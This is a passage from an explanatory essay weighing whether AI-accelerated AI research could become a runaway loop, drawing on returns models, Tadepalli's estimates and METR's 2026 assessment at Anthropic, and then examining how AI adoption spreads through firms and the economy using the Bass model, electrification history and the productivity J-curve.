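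The formula also sets no lower limit on how long a doubling takes. At r = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about 12 hours. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that growth can shoot up to infinity only if the generation time, the time to go once around the loop, shrinks rapidly towards zero. But training a new model takes a while. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly one every month or two.

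Suppose that no doubling can take less than a month. At r = 2, progress stops speeding up after the eighth doubling, a little over three years in, and efficiency then doubles every month. That is still about a 4,000-fold increase each year, so the limit keeps efficiency from becoming infinite in a finite time but still allows very large gains.

### Why better AI needs more than efficiency

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research. It also treats research as one quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this second assumption implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

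Tadepalli, of the research group GovAI, models progress in two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks. Tadepalli proves that runaway progress requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do eventually set the pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour does not grow.

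Each part has its own returns, and the lower of the two determines what happens in the long run. Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, or 0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms.

The capability returns are harder to estimate, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead and assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. Tadepalli estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

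Both figures are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values and found a runaway in 49% of them. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, since the data are noisy and mostly predate today's use of AI in research. Better data on efficiency would help most. None of the combinations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to a runaway, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

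Other published estimates of the returns to software research also fall on both sides of 1. Tadepalli's list includes central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models.

The efficiency estimate may be too high because it counts only people as research input, though AI companies also bought far more chips for experiments over the same years. If those chips contributed to the efficiency gains, and total research input grew 3.3-fold a year, the efficiency returns fall to 0.77 and the loop slows down. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiments and training, so it cannot show whether a shortage of chips for either would stop a runaway.

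The capability estimate has a wider margin for error, but its assumptions are less well supported. METR chose its tasks to test AI, so their lengths may not match those of real research tasks. Tadepalli justifies a sharp cut-off at the horizon with Ord's claim of a constant failure rate, which Ord has since withdrawn. Still, the capability returns stay above 1 as long as horizons on real research tasks double at least every 15 months, and on METR's tasks they have doubled about every four months.

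### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

These estimates come from trends in a period when people did nearly all the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on what happens when AI does a good deal of it. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, where they saw data on computing power and staffing, saw test results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

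METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's version of the ECI, which has a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had estimated 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

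The size of the speed-up depends on how METR analysed the data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave speed-up factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, in which case part of the speed-up would not be real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors.

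Comparing Anthropic with its own past at least avoids the common mistake of reading a change in the mix of companies as faster growth by each one. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies other than Google grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout, OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Growth in the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it, and neither company had to grow faster than before.

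METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. METR based this judgement on interviews and internal data, and calls it substantially uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

Some researchers at other companies were sceptical. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, written by an OpenAI employee, mentions the objection that Anthropic's progress seems to come from spending on computing power that is growing even faster. METR had already said it was confident that training compute did not start growing faster. Steady growth in compute can explain why models improve, but not why they began to improve faster. However, METR's statement covers only training, and Anthropic also uses chips to run experiments and AI agents. Spending on those may well have sped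 up, which would be part of how AI speeds up research.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the company's Mythos Preview model had raised their output fourfold, according to The Decoder. In informal polls in October, users of the company's best internal model put the gain at about 12-fold on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered them with little thought and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company equally. Large gains on some tasks could still be consistent with a much smaller overall gain. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and did nothing for the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast.

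AI helped mostly as an assistant. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers reported "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). One of METR's team had also received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's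 work. On the other side, METR's conclusion was not what its staff had expected. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the team had not expected a substantial speed-up. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name for the loop in which AI builds better AI.)

Shortly before METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it might soon reach its internal threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" caused by AI. In that report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

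### Why a doubled pace is not yet a runaway

A doubled pace of progress may be a one-off gain or the start of runaway acceleration, and the returns model shows how to tell which. Suppose a company's research effort has been growing 2.4-fold a year, about as fast as AI companies' staff, and AI then permanently doubles that effort in a single step. Progress is twice as fast at first. But total past research also grows faster, so each further doubling takes more work, and a year later progress is only about 27% faster than it would have been without AI. That percentage does not depend on r.

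A one-off gain would therefore mostly fade within a year. If Anthropic's progress is still twice as fast as its old rate in late 2027, AI's contribution or some other input must have kept growing. METR saw some signs that growth rates had risen further in recent months. It also says it may be overstating the speed-up, because the index mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

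thezvi also quotes METR's finding that no shortage of ideas, chips or data seemed likely to halt progress over the following 12 months. METR was not confident of this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

### The case against a runaway

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, estimated in September that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to do research on its own eventually, but thinks diminishing returns would slow progress even then.

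If the strength of Naam's loop corresponds to r, his estimate puts r between 0.1 and 0.2, well below the lowest central estimate on Tadepalli's list, 0.83. At r = 0.2, each doubling would take 16 times as long as the last, and AI progress would almost stop once research effort stopped growing. Past efficiency gains would then be hard to explain, because efficiency has grown about as fast as staff. Naam may be right that r is below 1, but 0.1 to 0.2 looks too low.

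Naam's evidence on how much research AI can do alone is stronger. OpenAI's data showed its models completing, without help, 86% of research tasks that take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, the tasks they completed 80% of the time took a person about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. Naam compares this with the roughly four hours that test scores implied for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 16 times as long. The scenario *AI 2027* had forecast about 11 hours by July, 44 times the 15 minutes in OpenAI's data.

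METR's results show that AI can speed research up a great deal despite this gap. An assistant that does 15-minute jobs well can save a researcher much of the day. But a fully automatic loop needs AI to complete projects that take people weeks or months, and by Naam's figures it was still far from that in July.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas base their case on research getting harder, with each advance taking more work than the last. This happens in every version of the returns model, including the explosive ones. At r = 2, each doubling needs 41% more research than the one before, but the amount of research AI can do grows faster than that. The increasing difficulty prevents a runaway only if each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last, which means r is below 1. We can't tell from the published estimates whether it is.

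Copies of an AI may also add less than their number suggests. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that running many agents in parallel solves more problems in less time, but helps much less with harder ones. In the experiments he cites, the gains on hard problems diminish very quickly and may stop altogether. He concedes that the data are sparse. OpenAI's success on the Navier–Stokes problem with up to 10,000 agents counts somewhat against his argument, though nobody has said how well fewer agents would have done.

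This objection weakens the case for a runaway more than the general point about costs does. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 comes from the record of human teams, so it already allows for people duplicating one another's work. But a thousand copies of one model would probably produce more similar ideas than a thousand people would. If extra copies added only half as much as extra people, in percentage terms, the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to about 0.54, and each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the last.

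Some sceptics accept that AI speeds up AI research in a feedback loop, but still don't expect a sudden jump in capability. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) predicted in March that coding assistants would help bring a year or more of rapid progress without a fast takeoff. Events since then fit his forecast, but the early stages of a fast takeoff would look much the same.

### The case for one

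Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down a great deal. Before the update, even the author who expected such AI soonest gave only even odds that it would arrive before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

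Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, presumably METR's finding about Anthropic. The forecast is therefore more an interpretation of METR's evidence than a separate reason to expect a runaway. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has a mixed record. thezvi calculates that a doubled pace of research is several months ahead of the scenario, but Naam's comparison puts AI far behind it on the length of research tasks AI can do alone.

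OpenAI's figures on research tasks of two to four hours give a rough check on the date. Between March and October, its agents' success rate on these tasks doubled to 46%, a gain of about 1.05 in log-odds. At that pace they would reach 80% around the end of August 2027 and 98% at the start of 2029. To replace the best researchers, they would also have to handle projects far longer than four hours. For that to happen in 2027, progress on real research would have to speed up well beyond the 2026 rate. The loop might speed it up that much, but nobody has yet seen it do so. OpenAI's own goal for an AI researcher is March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

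Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, because it also offers checkable results and plenty of practice. Some parts of the job fit this description well. For example, a lab can find out in minutes whether a program trains a model faster.

Other parts of AI research fit badly, because testing an idea can use a large share of a company's chips. In mathematics, OpenAI could accept a success rate of about 6% because a failed attempt used little compute. But if AI proposed 4,000 ways to improve training, and each test took 1% of a company's chips for a week, the company would need 40 weeks to test them all, even using all its chips. To go faster, AI would have to be much better at guessing which ideas will work, and this judgement is hard to train because the feedback arrives slowly.

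METR and Epoch AI found in their tests that AI was still weak at such judgement in 2026, though METR saw clear improvement over the year. Patel's comparison therefore holds for programming, which probably accounts for most of the speed-up in AI research, but AI may take longer to become good at choosing experiments.

### How an explosion can become an S-curve

In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Google DeepMind expects frictions to bend this kind of growth into an S-curve. The returns model can illustrate this if r falls as the easy improvements run out. Suppose r starts at 2 and drops by 0.2 with each doubling of efficiency, and the first doubling takes a year.

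The doublings get shorter at first, down to about seven months each for the fourth and fifth. Then r falls below 1 and the doublings get longer. The eighth takes 21 months, the ninth nearly six years and the tenth about a century. Efficiency rises 128-fold in the first five and a third years and less than eightfold in the following century. The drop of 0.2 is an invented figure, and a slower decline would allow a much larger gain before the curve flattened.

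Over the first five years, people would see progress accelerate and then slow, and for most of that time they could not tell whether r was falling. METR's measurements at Anthropic could come from the early part of such a curve, from runaway acceleration, or from a one-off gain that is about to fade.

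## How working AI spreads through firms and the economy

AI may be speeding up research inside the companies that build it, but it changes the rest of the economy only when other people use it. The trading firm Citadel Securities argued that commentators confuse these two processes, according to Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026). Using AI to build better models does not make an insurance company change its routines any faster.

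### The Bass model

In 1969 Frank Bass, who studied marketing, published a model of how new products spread that forecasters still use. He assumed that some people adopt a product because of advertising or their own judgement, while others copy people who already have it. The speed of adoption is

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

Here F is the share of eventual users who have adopted so far, and 1 − F is the share who have not. The constant p measures outside influence, and q measures imitation, which has more effect as the number of users grows. If q is zero, adoption is fastest on the first day and slows after that. If p is zero, the formula becomes the logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, but adoption never starts because there is no first user to copy.

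When q is larger than p, adoption is fastest after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years. By then the share of eventual users who have adopted is 1/2 − p/(2q).

In 1990 Fareena Sultan, John Farley and Donald Lehmann pooled 213 published applications of the model and found average values of 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q. With those values, 4% of eventual users adopt in the first year and 15% within three years. Adoption is fastest after about 6.2 years, when 46% of eventual users have adopted and another 11% are joining each year. After ten years 81% have adopted.

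The software engineer Kent Beck, in *Reflexive AI usage is now a baseline expectation at Shopify*, adds that people copy others like themselves, so a technology can spread widely in one profession and barely reach another. The model also has the ceiling problem, since a forecaster has to guess how many people will eventually use the product. And it counts someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who uses it all day.

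### How factories took up electricity

The favourite precedent for AI is the electrification of American factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. At the time, a factory's steam engine typically turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many factory owners first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts. Buteau reports in *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that this swap brought almost no measurable gain in productivity.

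The gain from electricity came when factory owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then remove the drive shafts, move into lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan add in *AI as Normal Technology* that firms also had to hire and train workers differently, and could only learn how by experimenting.

Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery in 1899, about half in 1920 and 78% in 1929, according to David and the historian Warren Devine. The figures fit a logistic curve well, because the log-odds rose by about 0.14 a year both before and after 1920. At that pace, the share takes 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Manufacturing productivity growth jumped only in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

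The economy-wide gains from steam took longer still. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that they came only after 1830, according to the IMF (2025), more than 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769. The sectors that used steam were at first too small to have much effect on the economy as a whole.

AI should spread faster than electric motors did, because a firm does not have to abandon a building to use it. The two are more alike in the need to experiment. Nobody in 1890 knew the best factory layout for electric motors, and few managers today know how to organise an office around AI.

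### Why output can fall before it rises

When a firm adopts a new general-purpose technology, its staff spend time redesigning work, retraining and cleaning up data. Statisticians count those hours as a cost but do not count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity dips. Later, when the firm uses the know-how, measured productivity rises by more than the new equipment alone would explain. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

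In an invented example using the Bass model, an industry adopts AI at the average pace above. Each firm loses 20% of its output in the year it reorganises, then produces 10% more than before in every later year.

| Year | Firms that have adopted | Industry output, compared with no adoption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | −0.7% |
| 2 | 9% | −0.6% |
| 4 | 23% | −0.1% |
| 6 | 44% | +1.2% |
| 8 | 65% | +3.4% |
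| 10 | 81% | +6.0% |

In year 4, an economist would find nearly a quarter of firms using AI but no gain in the industry's output, even though all of those firms will eventually be better off.

People can also use the J-curve to excuse a technology that never produces gains, since a failure also begins with costs and no gains. Beck makes the same point about adoption curves, which look the same early on whether the technology succeeds or fails. Anyone who uses the J-curve to explain weak results should therefore say when they expect gains.

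Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, partly by making research more efficient. They note that its contribution to growth depends on how quickly the economy reaches that higher level, and that integrating such technologies has historically taken a long time. A 10% gain in output adds about 1 percentage point a year to growth if it arrives over ten years, but only about 0.3 points if it takes thirty.

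### The work that AI leaves untouched

Even a firm that has finished reorganising runs into a limit. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work instant and people still do the rest at their old speed. The work as a whole then goes at most

1 / (1 − s)

times as fast. At 50% the limit is 2, at 90% it is 10 and at 95% it is 20. Someone with a ten-hour job still has five hours of it left after AI has taken over half.

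The same formula can be written as 1 + s/(1 − s), which is one plus the odds. Steady gains in the log-odds of s multiply the odds by a constant factor every year, so the speed of the work ends up growing exponentially. If the odds rise ninefold a year, the pace used earlier for the mathematician's lemmas, the limit goes like this:

| Year | Share of the work that AI does | Highest possible speed |
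|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.01 times |
| 1 | 10% | 1.1 times |
| 2 | 50% | 2 times |
| 3 | 90% | 10 times |
| 4 | 98.8% | 82 times |

In the first two years, AI's share of the work grows from almost nothing to half, and output at most doubles. In the next two, AI takes over the other half, and output can rise 41-fold. Output would therefore grow relatively little for years and then rise sharply, even though AI's share of the work followed an ordinary S-curve. This is the best argument for the effect-jump claim in the economy as a whole, because it doesn't require a leap in capability.

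The steep part of the curve, however, depends on AI eventually taking over nearly all the work. If 10% of the work always stays with people, because a client wants to meet a person or a regulator needs six months, the speed levels off at ten times the original. The time people spend checking AI's answers also counts toward the share that stays with people, so the steep part starts only if checking shrinks too.

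A firm that can work ten times as fast may not sell ten times as much. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the value of a task tends to fall once machines do it cheaply, and that people move to tasks machines cannot yet do. The share of the economy's spending that goes to those tasks then rises again.

### Two studies of programmers' output

Programming is a good place to look for this limit because AI now does so much of the coding. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

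The formula for untouched work gives a rough idea of what could produce such a gap. If coding had been about 36% of the work of producing a release, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30%. Making coding instant would raise them by only about 56%. This calculation is loose, because the 2.8 figure comes from the largest gain the researchers found, 180%, and the releases may not come from the same programmers. The extra code may also be less valuable, as METR's survey respondents suggested about their own extra work.

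The flat downloads suggest a limit outside the firm. People have only so much time and attention for software, and AI does not increase either.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per developer doubled, and the share that coworkers later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against the idea that AI-written code soon breaks, but weaker evidence that useful work doubled, because developers under orders to produce more can split one change into two, and people reverse only the mistakes they notice.

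The studies are compatible because AI can double the output of one step without obvious harm, while the finished product, which needs many other steps, improves far less.

### Three speeds in "AI as Normal Technology"

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI's economic effects will be slow, and they distinguish stages that move at different speeds. AI methods, such as large language models, can improve suddenly. Applications take longer because a product has to be reliable as well as capable, and adoption takes longest. Narayanan's slides on the subject, *AI as Normal Technology*, give an AI code editor as an example of an application and individuals making simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption.

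Kapoor and Narayanan's main example of a slow application is self-driving cars. In principle the cars improve as AlphaZero did, by using experience to get better and then gathering more. AlphaZero needed a few hours, but the cars needed over two decades because developers could not put unsafe cars on the roads to learn faster. Errors in office work do less harm, but much of what an organisation knows is not written down. Kapoor and Narayanan think each industry, and sometimes each firm, will have to go through its own trial and error.

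"AI as Normal Technology" reports that adoption is slowest where mistakes are most serious. Of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

They say the argument holds however fast the methods improve. When many readers warmed to it after the lukewarm reception of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither one disappointing model nor one breakthrough was a reason to change one's mind about it. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about use and output can count against the argument, and progress such as the Riemann proof hardly can.

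### The AI Futures Project's reply

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a July 2025 response to Kapoor and Narayanan from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that they looked at the most cautious users, while the boldest users determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to adopt a prediction tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without any of them. The paper cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and in which use of AI by legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

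It also argued that most of the economy can adopt AI later, because the most important users are AI companies, the government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and know their own models well, so little stops them from using AI to build better AI, which they could then use to overcome obstacles elsewhere. The group expects progress to be continuous but very steep, and compares its forecast to the face of Mount Everest.

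Narayanan and Kapoor replied in September that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but most may ignore it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. They also disputed the figures on doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

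The 76% and 12% figures are hard to compare because the surveys asked different questions. The AI Futures Project is right that individuals can adopt AI without their employer's permission. But the gains from electricity came from reorganizing factories, and doctors who consult chatbots privately don't bring about a similar reorganization of their hospitals.

In November 2025 the two sides wrote a joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology, and will spread fairly gradually, until someone builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that if developers build and deploy such AI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed. Kapoor and Narayanan think strong AGI cannot be built in a laboratory, because it would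 have to learn from the real world at the world's pace.

The two sides now agree on less. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but within a year it had produced important results in mathematics largely on its own. The AI Futures Project has moved its forecast for AI that can replace the best AI researchers forward to 2027.

Critics were still replying to the essay in 2026. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities. That is nearly right, given what the joint article concedes, but it leaves out how long firms would take to use such an AI, and decades of delay would matter a lot to workers. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that the essay stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true,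 but that wish isn't evidence about AI either way.

By Kapoor and Narayanan's account, Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026) accepts their view of the labour market, since growth was average and unemployment below 5%, but not their view of the dangers. They do agree that harm from AI can spread faster than its benefits, because an attacker who misuses AI does not have to wait for an organisation to change.

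### How many people and firms use AI

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated that generative AI took up between 0.5% and 3.5% of American working hours in August 2024. When they repeated their survey in August 2025, about 55% of adults under 65 used generative AI, and it took up 5.7% of all working hours, up from 4.1% the previous November.

The log-odds of the share of working hours spent using AI rose by about 0.46 a year. This is roughly three times as fast as the rise of electric motors in factories, and close to the pace of the average product in the Bass model, whose log-odds eventually rise by p + q, or 0.41, a year. If the share kept rising at that rate, AI would take up half of all working hours around the end of 2031. But the trend rests on only two surveys nine months apart, and the ceiling is surely below 100%, because much work happens away from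 a screen. More capable agents may also have sped up the rise since the second survey. But an agent that works alone for an hour may add little to the time a person spends using AI, so hours of use will become a worse measure as AI improves.

Survey estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. The US Census Bureau's estimate rose from about 10% to about 17% in late 2025, when the bureau started asking about AI use in any business function instead of only in producing goods and services.

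Far more firms use AI than report effects from it. Krass's *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* cites a 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research in which eight in ten senior executives reported no effect of AI on their organisation's employment or productivity, and a 2025 MIT report that 95% of organisations were getting no return on their spending on generative AI. The MIT figure looks too gloomy beside a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, in which 37% said AI contributed to their organisation's operating profits, according to Arab News' *The long road to a post-AI world*.

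Executives may miss gains that employees keep for themselves by finishing early. Still, both surveys from 2026 suggest that most firms using AI have not yet seen it affect their results. This is consistent with both the early part of a J-curve and a technology that helps only with small tasks.

### Falling prices

Price is one barrier to adoption that is disappearing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold drop, compared with the 47-fold drop expected over 18 months at the average rate.

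Falling prices can suddenly make AI worth using on a task, even if its abilities stay the same. Suppose a firm pays an employee $100 to do a job, and an AI can do it for $1,000 worth of computing plus $50 worth of an employee's time to check the result. A year later the computing costs $77 and the total is $127, still more than the employee's pay. After two years the computing costs $6, the total is $56, and the firm switches. Further cuts in computing prices can save it at most another $6 per job, because the $50 checking cost remains.

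Price matters most where computing or development is the main expense. Krass describes an MIT study which found that the tasks worth automating with computer vision, AI that interprets images, made up less than 4% of American pay, because building a system for one small task costs too much. The researchers suggest spreading the cost over many users, for example by having one vendor serve a whole industry. A general-purpose model is designed to serve many users, which is one reason to expect language models to spread faster than earlier specialised systems.

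Epoch's figure describes the price of a fixed level of ability, but many firms move to the newest model and give it longer jobs, so their bills can rise while prices fall. OpenAI's researchers, at $2,400 a day each, are an extreme case.

### Whether AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that, measured by number of users, AI is spreading faster than most technologies in history, although newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones. About 40% of American adults used generative AI within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

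Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a personal computer was expensive, while a chatbot can be free. They also object to a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, years faster than Instagram and Netflix. Instagram was not much use until people's friends joined, and Netflix started with a limited catalogue and a subscription fee. They add that ChatGPT then took about another year to reach 200 million users, so new users per month fell from about 50 million to about 8 million.

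The Bass model does not predict an early surge followed by a slowdown, since the number of new users per period should rise until almost half of the eventual total have joined. A burst of publicity probably drew in curious people first, and others then began, more slowly, to copy colleagues and friends. This copying turned out to be strong, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users by October 2025. The slowdown that Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to was therefore no better a guide to later growth than the first two months.

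Measured by hours of work, AI is spreading faster than electric motors did, but at an ordinary pace for a consumer product. Kapoor and Narayanan think it may even have spread more slowly than the personal computer, after accounting for how intensively people use each, but nobody has comparable figures on hours to settle this. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, told a conference in November that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable" (*GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, 2026).

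AI shows no sign yet of being ahead of earlier technologies in its effect on output. Programming will probably be the first real test, because adoption is furthest along there. If slow reorganisation is holding back software releases, the increase in releases should grow well beyond 30% over the next few years, even with the models firms already have. If the limit is the work AI doesn't yet do, the increase will stay near 30% until AI also takes over reviewing, testing and deciding what to build.
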